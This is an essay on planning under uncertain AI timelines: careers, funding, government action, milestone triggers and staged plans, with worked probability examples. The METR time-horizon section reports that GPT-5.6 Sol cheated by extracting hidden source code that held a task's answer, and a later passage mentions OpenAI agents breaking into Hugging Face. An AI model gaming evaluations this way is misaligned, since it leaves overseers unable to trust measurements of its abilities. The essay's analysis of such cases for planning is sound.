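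Unfinished long-term research may be worth more than it seems. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people can hand an incomplete research programme to the first AI systems able to do research. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. In the formula, f no longer drops to zero when AI arrives before the work is finished.

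A critic replied that early arrival would still cut the usefulness of such research to roughly a tenth. If a five-year research programme keeps a tenth of its value when AI interrupts it, then at a 35% chance of early arrival its expected value is 68.5% of the full amount instead of 65%, still slightly less than the quicker project's 70%. If it keeps half its value when interrupted, the figure rises to 82.5%, well above the quicker project's. The argument works best for research that an AI could continue from notes, and applies much less to a half-written book meant to persuade the public.

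### A career

A person can move too early, by acting as though AI will arrive soon when it won't, or too late, by still preparing when it arrives. Suppose a student can start work now and produce one unit of work a year, or train for four years and then produce three units a year.

| AI arrives after | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 units | 0 units |
| 6 years | 6 units | 6 units |
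| 12 years | 12 units | 24 units |

The student loses three units by training if AI arrives in three years and twelve by skipping training if it arrives in twelve, so wrongly planning for the early date is the bigger mistake. If the two dates are equally likely, she should train unless her work would have more than four times as much leverage if AI arrives on the earlier date.

The asymmetry reverses for someone who is already skilled. If four years of training would raise a researcher's output by only a tenth, the training would increase her total output only if AI were more than 44 years away. She should work now even if her median forecast is late. The asymmetry also reverses for a student if her training would teach her only what AI systems will soon do.

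Fear of regret is a poor guide to dividing effort between early and late arrival. Ord says that people fear feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of their work obsolete, but that work may still have been a good choice. Cotton-Barratt noticed the same fear about preparing for early arrival, because those years will look wasted if AI doesn't come early, even if they were a sensible precaution. He suspected that this put more people off working on early arrival than on late. Now that early dates are common in the field, peer pressure may push newcomers toward working on early arrival.

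Ord recommends that individuals specialise and that the community as a whole cover every plausible date. A researcher who splits her week between a quick evaluation and a theory that takes twenty years to develop will probably do both badly. She can leave the hedging to the community, provided someone checks that it covers both kinds of work.

### A funder

Spending too late looks like a worse mistake than spending too early, because money a funder still has when AI arrives can do very little to prepare for it, while money she spends too early at least buys something. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

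A funder can compare the yearly chance of arrival with how fast her money grows. A 20% chance within five years is about 4.4% a year, so saving makes sense only if a dollar will buy at least 4.6% more useful work next year. If the true five-year chance is 35%, the required growth is 9%. In 2014 Ord expected ordinary investments to double what money could buy in two or three decades, which is 2.3% to 3.5% a year and too slow in either case. Growth of 10% to 25% a year from recruiting people and donors is fast enough in both cases, though 10% is barely enough if the five-year chance is 35%. A funder who wants to help in case of late arrival should therefore usually pay for this kind of growth instead of saving the money.

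The asymmetry reverses when there are too few good people to fund. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within a year or two. A funder loses little by holding money back if extra grants would go to weak projects. They also think a slower transition would give funders time to use AI systems as safety researchers, which would let them spend far more without finding and training people. A funder who expects this should keep some money in a form she can spend quickly.

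Waiting also carries the risk that funding will disappear. The Center on Long-Term Risk's paper names the FTX Foundation among the funders who would play a crucial role, but the foundation lost its money when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt in November 2022.

### A government

Governments need more lead time than most researchers and lose more by being late, so even a forecast of late arrival can be a reason for them to start now. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, people argued that safety research and international talks should start at once because advanced AI might arrive in 10 to 20 years. Many sceptics now expect it in about the same number of years, but some of them treat that as a reason to wait.

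Disagreement among experts doesn't justify waiting either. 80,000 Hours compares waiting to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode, which no sensible passenger would do just because the other 70% disagreed.

Ord compares the situation to that of a town beside a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case of an early eruption, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which would take too long to help if the volcano erupted next year. For AI, emergency powers and a way of getting information from AI companies would be like the evacuation plan, while treaties and new institutions would be like the earthworks. The effort of preparing for early arrival is small compared with the harm of having nothing ready, and most of the work stays useful if AI is late.

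The asymmetry reverses for measures that do damage if AI arrives late. Ord's example is the US controls on sales of advanced chips to China. They may slow China for some years, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. If AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build one and could be ahead. According to Ord, the White House considered this when it wrote the controls but was focused on earlier dates.

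If there is a 20% chance of early arrival, such a measure is worth taking only if it would do more than four times as much good on early arrival as harm on late arrival. At 35%, the threshold falls to a little under twice as much. A biased forecast matters a great deal here, because a policy that is a mistake at 20% can be a good choice at 35%.

A government can also change when AI arrives, while an author deciding whether to write a book has to take the date as given. Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. One reader of his essay argues that early arrival makes slowing AI down more valuable than safety research, because there would be too little time to finish the research. A moratorium that worked would move probability from the early periods in the formula to the later ones, so more of the slow projects would be finished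 in time.

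## Which milestones can trigger a change of plan

A planner who can't tell whether a forecast is biased can start with a plan that suits the forecast date and change it when better evidence arrives. She needs milestones, which are observable events, defined in advance, that are more likely on some timelines than others. A milestone becomes a trigger when she ties it to a particular action, such as dropping a slow project.

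### What makes a milestone useful

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly reaching a milestone by a set date supports an early AI timeline over a late one. It is the chance of reaching the milestone by that date if AI arrives early, divided by the chance if AI arrives late. If an AI system has a 60% chance of passing some test by the end of 2027 on the early timeline and a 15% chance on the late one, the ratio is 4.

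Suppose she gives early arrival a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If a system passes the test, she multiplies the odds by 4 and gets 1 to 1, or 50%. If none passes by the date, the ratio is 40% divided by 85%, or about 0.47, and her probability falls to about 11%. Either result could change a plan. In the example of Ord's book, the author should switch to the quicker project once the chance of early arrival passes 30%. Starting from 20%, a ratio of a little over 1.7 is enough.

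Some tests are informative mainly when AI fails them. If AI has a 95% chance of passing a test on the early timeline and a 90% chance on the late one, a pass raises a planner's probability of the early timeline from 20% to 21%, but a failure cuts it to 11%.

A milestone must also come early enough to complete the action it triggers before AI arrives. If a new regulator takes three years to set up, a milestone that comes one year before arrival is too late to trigger its creation. Someone independent should measure whether the milestone has been reached, and AI developers shouldn't be able to reach it with a system that lacks the ability it stands for.

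All these conditions are hard to meet at once, because the most informative milestones tend to come late. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters would raise theirs to 18% if AI systems beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The specialists would raise theirs only to 20.5%. Neither group would change its forecast much if AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long research problems, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

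The specialists would think a tripling more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. That implies a ratio above 4, but by then it may be too late for a project that takes several years. These ratios are rough because there were only 18 participants.

### Time horizons and benchmarks

METR is independent, and its time horizon measure has followed a fairly regular trend, so a planner can say in advance what horizon to expect under each timeline. But METR can measure the horizon well only if its tasks include some that the best systems fail. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Opus 4.6's successor, Claude Mythos Preview,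 could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

Cheating caused a bigger problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
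| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the tasks to be reliable |

A planner who had set a trigger at 24 hours could have argued either way about whether Sol had reached it. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing systems. Anyone who bases a trigger on this measure should therefore decide in advance how to count cheating and what to do if METR declines to give a reliable figure.

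In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Citing figures from *The Information*, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

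If that pace continues, the horizon will be about ten work weeks in November 2027. At one doubling every 170 days, the pace Redwood Research predicted in 2025, it would be between four and five weeks. The faster trend's figure is 2.3 times the slower one's, but the top of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom. Unless the new tasks narrow the ranges a great deal, one reading a year from now won't show which trend AI is following, though several readings from different systems might.

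It is also unclear how well success on these tasks predicts success at real work. METR scores most of them automatically, and few penalize mistakes or require working with others. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative sample of people. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His criticism does weaken the case for treating a long horizon as evidence of early arrival, but his conclusion goes too far. A stalled horizon would still be good evidence for late arrival, because systems that can't do long, well-defined tasks are unlikely to manage long, messy ones.

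OpenAI's internal figures support part of the criticism. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. So they reach 50% success only on tasks of a few hours or less, under a tenth of a work week.

How fast this internal horizon is growing depends on the success rate used to define it. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on tasks twice as long. If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, the task length that agents can handle at a fixed, fairly low success rate doubled every three to five months, about as fast as METR's horizon. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much slower growth at 80% success than METR's trend predicts. A planner whose plan changes only when AI is reliable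 should therefore use the 80% figure.

Other benchmarks tend to stop being useful soon after planners notice them. One tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers. According to Anthropic, they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A planner who had used this test as a trigger would have had one chance to act on it. She would also have needed to predict how much sooner it would saturate on the early timeline than on the late one, which forecasters have been poor at.

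METR has proposed a measure that is harder to saturate. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a person would get the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI gets more improvement for the money. METR tested six systems on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, in which a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 of human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons from $0 to $3,300. The best two systems cut training time by about 1% and 1.5%. A planner could set a trigger at a horizon of $100,000 without worrying about a maximum score. However, one contest is a narrow basis for a plan, and METR says its estimate of human cost is very uncertain.

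METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The first useful one would be a good milestone because it would show progress on the part of research where AI is weakest, and people who need such evaluations would be judging it. Usefulness would still be a matter of opinion, so a planner should ask for several successes, preferably from judges who don't know whether a person or a machine did the work.

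### The pace of AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index should start rising faster. The index is independent and stays useful when one benchmark saturates, but outsiders can't use it to see systems that companies haven't released.

METR had access to such systems when it spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index. Its scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from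 a single jump.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But the index could understate future acceleration if AI takes over more of the research.

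Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removals, arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. He may well be right, but a planner who uses this measure has to trust METR's judgement.

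One such reading strongly shifted the AI Futures Project's forecasts. If AI caused 80% of a 90% increase in pace, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the group's, a speedup that large by November had a less than 4% chance. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They gave top-expert AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

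Measurement error can greatly weaken the evidence from a surprise like this. Suppose a true speedup of 1.7 had a 30% chance on the early timeline and a 4% chance on the late one, making it 7.5 times as likely on the early timeline. If the measurement is wrong a fifth of the time, the chance of a report of such a speedup is 38% on the early timeline and 22% on the late one, so the report is only 1.7 times as likely on the early timeline. Most of the reports on the late timeline would be false alarms. The error rate is invented, but METR would not be surprised if the whole acceleration, from AI and everything else, were only 1.3. A planner should treat METR's finding as a reason to start cheap preparations and look for a second measurement, but should be slower to cancel long projects because of it.

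The companies' own measures give more frequent readings. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude, under human supervision, had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the measure isn't independent. Claude's share also doesn't translate directly into pace. Anthropic put its overall acceleration at 1.5 times or more in documents from about the same time, and later at 1.7 times, so the large rise in Claude's share had not clearly doubled the pace.

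Staff opinion is even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Making each person faster doesn't speed up the company by the same amount, because experiments still take time and computing power.

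### The automated coder, revenue and employment

Nobody can directly observe the automated coder milestone, because no company has to choose between its software engineers and its AI. But companies can ask their staff about smaller sacrifices. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A yearly survey could track how close that figure gets to 100%. The results would be easy to influence, though, and people might answer differently if they really had to lose their colleagues.

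The automated coder also comes late, only one to three years before top-expert AI in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. It could trigger emergency measures, but it would come too late to start a research field.

Revenue is harder to fake, particularly since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and now has to publish accounts. A long stall in revenue would be evidence that advanced AI will arrive late. Rapid growth is weaker evidence that it will arrive early because, as Bouchard objected, profitable but limited AI would also produce it.

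Employment is the least useful trigger. If companies automate AI research before other work, AI could advance a long way while most people keep their jobs. If AI improves slowly, businesses have more time to reorganise, and large job losses could come well before AGI. So whether or not jobs are being lost doesn't clearly favour one timeline, and recessions make the figures harder to interpret.

| Measure | Latest reading | Independent? | Early enough for slow projects? | Would its absence mean much? |
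|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About one work week (November 2026) | Yes | Yes, if the trigger is set low | Yes, if growth stalls |
| Research-replication benchmark | Saturated within fifteen months | Mostly | Yes, but already used up | No longer |
| Expenditure horizon | $0 to $3,300 | Yes | Probably | Somewhat |
| AI-designed evaluations | None useful (November 2026) | Yes | Doubtful | Somewhat |
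| Epoch AI's index | About 14 points a year | Yes | Yes, but omits unreleased systems | Yes, if growth stalls |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier pace (October 2026) | Partly | Doubtful | Somewhat |
| Share of research Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | No | Doubtful | Somewhat |
| Automated coder | Researchers would trade 40% of headcount (autumn 2026) | No | No | Little, since companies may not announce it |
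| AI company revenue | $30.4 billion a year for three companies (end of 2025) | Yes, where auditors check it | Yes | Yes, if growth stalls |
| Employment | No reading that separates the timelines | Yes | No | Little |

No single measure passes every test. For a slow project, the time horizon and Epoch AI's index are the best available, and a planner can make the trigger more reliable by requiring both to cross a threshold. This helps less than it would if the two were independent, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

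### OpenAI's cyber threshold

AI companies have already tied actions to thresholds, and two of these companies reached one in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a High and a Critical level for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI can't deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards make the risk small enough. At the Critical level, it also needs such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

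In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, though Astra was not involved. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and containment and paused some training for two weeks. On 1 September, after more tests, *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

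OpenAI then restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted the risk of disrupting its customers' work, and it began to act before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. A good trigger should lead people to act before they are sure.

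But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided when the safeguards were good enough, with advice from a group of its own leaders. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a different evaluator might have required stronger safeguards before release.

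### Anthropic's pause and research thresholds

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This removes the pledge where it would matter most, because a company in a close race has the strongest reason to skimp on safeguards and loses the most by stopping.

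The policy still has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November, in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, Zinner reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

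The two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But whether the threshold has been crossed depends on how it is read. If AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's figures imply, the doubling hasn't happened yet. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the same report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have cited the 1.7 figure to put off a decision, but it used its discretion and triggered the threshold earlier than a strict reading would have.

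The new safety measures were more modest. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same post he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had finished training three internal models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait lasts about a third of the time between models, while the recommended wait would last until after the next model was ready.

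Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and promised a longer delay if its safety work wasn't good enough by then. In the meantime it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei stressed that no incident had forced the delay. It was a real sacrifice, and the company could equally have chosen not to make it.

### Triggers that a company can rewrite

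Planners can still use a company's thresholds as a source of news. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had reached one, and both acted in response. An investor document may be especially informative, because a company that misleads investors can face legal action. Anthropic also publishes *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of safety goals it has completed or substantially changed, so planners can see some of the rewriting.

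Planners can't count on a company to keep a promise to pause at a threshold, because it can withdraw the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Rather than delay its own rules because of such a promise, a government would do better to tie its action to the company's announcement that it has reached the threshold, or to an outside measurement, and to record the threshold's wording when it does so. If the company later weakens that wording, the change is also a milestone, because a company that expects to reach a threshold soon has more reason to weaken it than one that expects to take ten years. This is weak evidence that the company expects to reach the threshold soon, since pressure from competitors would have the same effect, but it takes almost no effort to collect.

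## Building a plan in stages

In a staged plan, once a planner has chosen her milestones, she decides in advance what to do if AI reaches each one and what to do if it doesn't. She starts some work now, prepares for other work without committing to it, and changes course when the evidence passes a threshold she has already written down.

### From flood defences to AI

Dutch water planners faced a similar problem before AI planners did. They have to prevent floods and store enough fresh water for the next century, without knowing how fast the sea will rise or how many people will live in the country. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a ten-step method for planning under this much uncertainty.

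The planner begins by setting a target, in numbers if she can. For each possible action, she estimates a sell-by date, when the action will no longer be enough to meet the target. She then draws the actions as lines on something like a metro map. Each line ends at the action's sell-by date and connects to the actions that could take over. She picks a few preferred routes, decides what to do now, and watches "signposts" such as the sea level or the area of farmland. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which she takes the next action.

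Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores much of the country's fresh water. They estimated that existing policy would be enough for about 30 years and that small improvements would add about ten. The government might eventually have to raise the water level a lot, but not before 2080. So they suggested leaving the level as it is and restricting what people build beside the lake, so that a later government could still raise it. When a sluice or dam needs maintenance anyway, engineers can adapt it to cope with a different water level.

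A policy's sell-by date depends heavily on its target. Later modelling suggested that existing policy would last about 50 years if the country could accept a water shortage once a decade. An AI plan needs an equally definite target, because nobody can say when a policy will stop meeting an aim like "be ready for AI".

This was a simplified trial based partly on expert judgement, and nobody had followed the plan to its end. Water planners also get decades of warning, while AI planners may get months. Even so, the Dutch planners found it very hard to detect a trend in peak river flows because the flows vary so much from year to year. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore suggest basing some triggers on things that change slowly and are easy to measure, such as which crops farmers grow.

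Triggers came to AI policy separately. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises of the form "if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". The developer also promises to delay release or further development until those safeguards are in place. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is advising a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer must ensure that determined users can't get such advice from it and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't ensure both shouldn't even store the model.

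Karnofsky argues that people can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on timelines. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect the company to do little more than run tests. He also recommends acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, because no test can show exactly when a model acquires it. His follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six capabilities that might warrant this kind of commitment. Karnofsky isn't a neutral judge of how well voluntary commitments work, since he helped to develop the idea, has urged companies to adopt it, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

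The two approaches complement each other. People with different forecasts can all agree to an if-then commitment, but it doesn't specify what to do if the capability fails to appear. The Dutch method adds a schedule, because planners have to work out how long each action will take and which cheap steps would keep an expensive option open.

### The steps and an example

For AI, the combined method has six steps:

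1. Divide the future into periods in which AI might arrive, and give each a probability.
2. List the possible actions, with the lead time of each and the periods in which it would help.
3. Start the actions that are worth doing whenever AI arrives.
4. Tie the other actions to triggers.
5. Set dates on which a missing milestone also changes the plan.
6. Decide who judges the milestones and who has the power to act.

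Suppose a planner is advising a government in January 2027. She gives advanced AI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a 40% chance between 2030 and 2036, and a 35% chance of arriving later or never. She splits the 25% by year, with none in 2027, a third in 2028 and two-thirds in 2029. All figures in this example are invented.

| Action | Lead time | When it helps | Decision in January 2027 |
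|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies report serious incidents | 6 months | Whenever AI arrives | Start now |
| Borrow specialists for an emergency team | 3 months | If AI arrives by 2029 | Wait for a trigger |
| Build a secure laboratory to test AI systems | 1 year | Whenever AI arrives, though a smaller one would do after 2029 | Compare the cost of waiting with its benefits |
| Train AI safety researchers at universities | 8 years | If AI arrives in 2035 or later | Start small and expand on a trigger |

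Incident reporting costs little and helps in every period, so the government should start it at once. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop that looked for actions like this. In July 2026, 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different futures, then worked backwards to find actions worth taking that year whichever future came about. An action can also be worth starting because people with different values all accept it. In the Dutch study, believers in strong government, environmentalists and believers in free markets preferred different long-term routes, but all could agree to start by using water more efficiently.

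The government needs to decide how probable early arrival must be before it borrows specialists for the emergency team. Suppose the team's work would be worth 10 units if AI arrives by 2029 and nothing otherwise, and the specialists' other work would be worth 4 units. Borrowing them is worthwhile if 10 times the probability of arrival by 2029 is more than 4, so the government should act if the probability is above 40% and wait if it is 25%.

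The planner chooses a milestone due by the end of 2027, such as an AI system completing a month-long research project to the satisfaction of an independent panel. For each period in which AI might arrive, she assumes it arrives then and estimates how likely AI is to reach the milestone on time.

| Arrival of advanced AI | Probability now | Chance of reaching the milestone | Probability if AI reaches it | Probability if AI misses it |
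|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2029 | 25% | 90% | 47% | 5% |
| 2030–36 | 40% | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| Later or never | 35% | 15% | 11% | 57% |

To get the fourth column, she first multiplies each probability in the second column by the chance in the third, which gives 22.5%, 20% and 5.25%. These add up to 47.75%, the overall chance that AI reaches the milestone. She then divides each by that total to get 47%, 42% and 11%. She calculates the last column the same way, using the chances of missing the milestone.

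As the expectation rule requires, her two possible forecasts for early arrival, weighted by their chances, average out to the 25% she started with.

If AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2027, the government borrows the specialists. If it doesn't, the government drops the emergency team and expands the university programme, because late arrival is then the most likely case. Without that deadline, officials could keep describing the milestone as "not yet reached" for years, holding specialists on standby while the slower work went short of money.

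The last step is to decide who acts. The planner should name the panel that will judge whether the milestone has been reached, and should get the emergency team's budget approved in advance. A minister could still overrule the trigger, but would have to publish the reasons.

Someone also has to revise the plan often. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which is meant to help British policymakers plan for several futures, replaces scenarios the office developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. A plan with a milestone due in twelve months can't wait that long for a review. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, the planner will also need new periods and milestones.

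### If the forecast is biased

Suppose the planner suspects that forecasters have been too slow and that her probabilities put AI too late, so she corrects them to 35% by 2029, 40% for 2030–36 and 25% after 2036. If AI reaches the milestone, the probabilities become 57%, 36% and 7%. If it misses, they become 8%, 45% and 47%.

The government still starts the emergency team only if AI reaches the milestone. Both the original and the corrected forecast put the probability of early arrival below 40% today, above 40% if AI reaches the milestone, and far below 40% if it doesn't, so the government doesn't have to decide whether the original forecast was biased. The result is the same for any starting probability of early arrival between 20% and 40%, if the planner keeps the probabilities of the other two periods in their original proportions. Below 20%, reaching the milestone wouldn't be enough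 to start the team, and the team should start now if the probability is already above 40%.

With other triggers, the suspected bias can change the decision. Suppose the university programme is worth expanding only if the chance of arrival after 2036 reaches 50%. When AI misses the milestone, that chance is 57% on the original forecast and 47% on the corrected one, so only the original forecast supports expanding. The planner shouldn't lower the threshold just to make the two forecasts agree, because it comes from the programme's costs and benefits. She could expand the programme part of the way, or wait for another milestone.

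### If the likelihoods are biased

The plan depends more heavily on the table's third column, which lists the chance of reaching the milestone on each timeline. If those estimates are wrong, the planner will misread later evidence.

Suppose the research project is much easier for AI than she thinks, and the true chances of reaching the milestone are 95%, 85% and 60% rather than her estimates of 90%, 50% and 15%. When AI reaches it, she calculates a 47% chance of early arrival and the government borrows the specialists. The correct figure is 30%, so this is a false alarm. Forecasters made much the same mistake about AI tests in 2022.

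Her margin for error is small. Her estimates imply that AI has a 34% chance of reaching the milestone if it does not arrive by 2029. If the true chance is above 45%, the trigger will start the team when it shouldn't.

The opposite error could do more harm. AI might miss the milestone for a reason that has little to do with its abilities, such as a flawed test or a panel that can't agree. Suppose the true chances of an official pass are 50%, 40% and 15%. After a miss, the planner would put the chance of early arrival at 5%, when it should be 19%. She would be right not to start the emergency team, but she might wrongly settle for the smaller laboratory.

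The same bias can affect both the forecast and the likelihoods. Someone who underestimates AI may put its arrival too late and also underestimate its chance of passing the test on every timeline. If we correct the forecast to 35%, 40% and 25% and raise the likelihoods to 95%, 85% and 60%, the chance of early arrival after reaching the milestone is 40%. The two errors nearly cancel out, and the decision to start the team is close.

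The planner can ask people who forecast early dates and people who forecast late dates to estimate the likelihoods separately, and look up how well each did on earlier tests. She can also repeat the calculation with several sets of likelihoods. If only one set would lead the team to start, she needs a second milestone, preferably one that wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the first.

### Actions with long lead times

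The testing laboratory takes a year to build. If the government starts now, the laboratory will be ready in January 2028. If it waits for the milestone result, the laboratory will be ready in January 2029 and AI could arrive first. The government should start when the expected loss from another period's delay is greater than the cost it would save by waiting plus the value of what it would learn:

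added chance of being too late × loss if too late > cost saved + value of learning

Suppose the country would lose 100 units by having no laboratory when AI arrives. Waiting a year leaves it without one if AI arrives in 2028, which has a probability of about 8% (a third of 25%). The expected loss from waiting is therefore about 8 units.

Waiting saves 4 units in running costs. It also lets the government learn how large a laboratory it needs. There is a 52% chance that AI misses the milestone, in which case a smaller laboratory will do and the government saves another 12 units. The information is therefore worth about 6 units. The total benefit of waiting is about 10 units, which is more than 8, so the government should wait.

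On the corrected forecast, waiting adds about a 12% chance of being too late (a third of 35%), for an expected loss of 12 units. AI is also less likely to miss the milestone, so the information gained by waiting is worth only about 5 units, and the total benefit of waiting is 9 units. The government should start now because the expected loss from waiting is larger than the benefit.

A biased forecast therefore matters more for the laboratory than for the emergency team, because the government has to decide about the laboratory before the evidence arrives. The team can wait for the milestone, which will correct most of the error.

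The government can reduce this problem by doing part of the work now. Suppose it can spend 3 units to find a site, pass the necessary laws and order the computers, which leaves only three months of work. It can then wait for the milestone result and have the laboratory ready by April 2028. The added chance of being too late falls to about 2% on the original forecast and 3% on the corrected one. This plan is better than building everything at once by about 5 units on the original forecast and 3 units on the corrected one. It is also better than plain waiting on both forecasts. The Dutch building restrictions work in the same way, since they cost little now and shorten the job that may come later.

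Waiting is often justified only because the planner can learn something by doing so. If no milestone were due in 2027, waiting would save the government only the 4 units of running costs, and it should start the laboratory now under either forecast. A planner who recommends delay should be able to say what evidence she is waiting for and when it will arrive.

### Late triggers, false alarms and disputes

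A trigger may come too late. The emergency team could be ready by April 2028, so it would miss only about 2 of the 25 percentage points of probability on early arrival. If it took a year to assemble, it would miss 8 of them. If it took two years, it would be ready in January 2030, after the period it was meant for. A planner can check each action by adding its lead time to the date when she will know the result. If that date is too late, she needs an earlier milestone, even a less reliable one, or has to start part of the work now.

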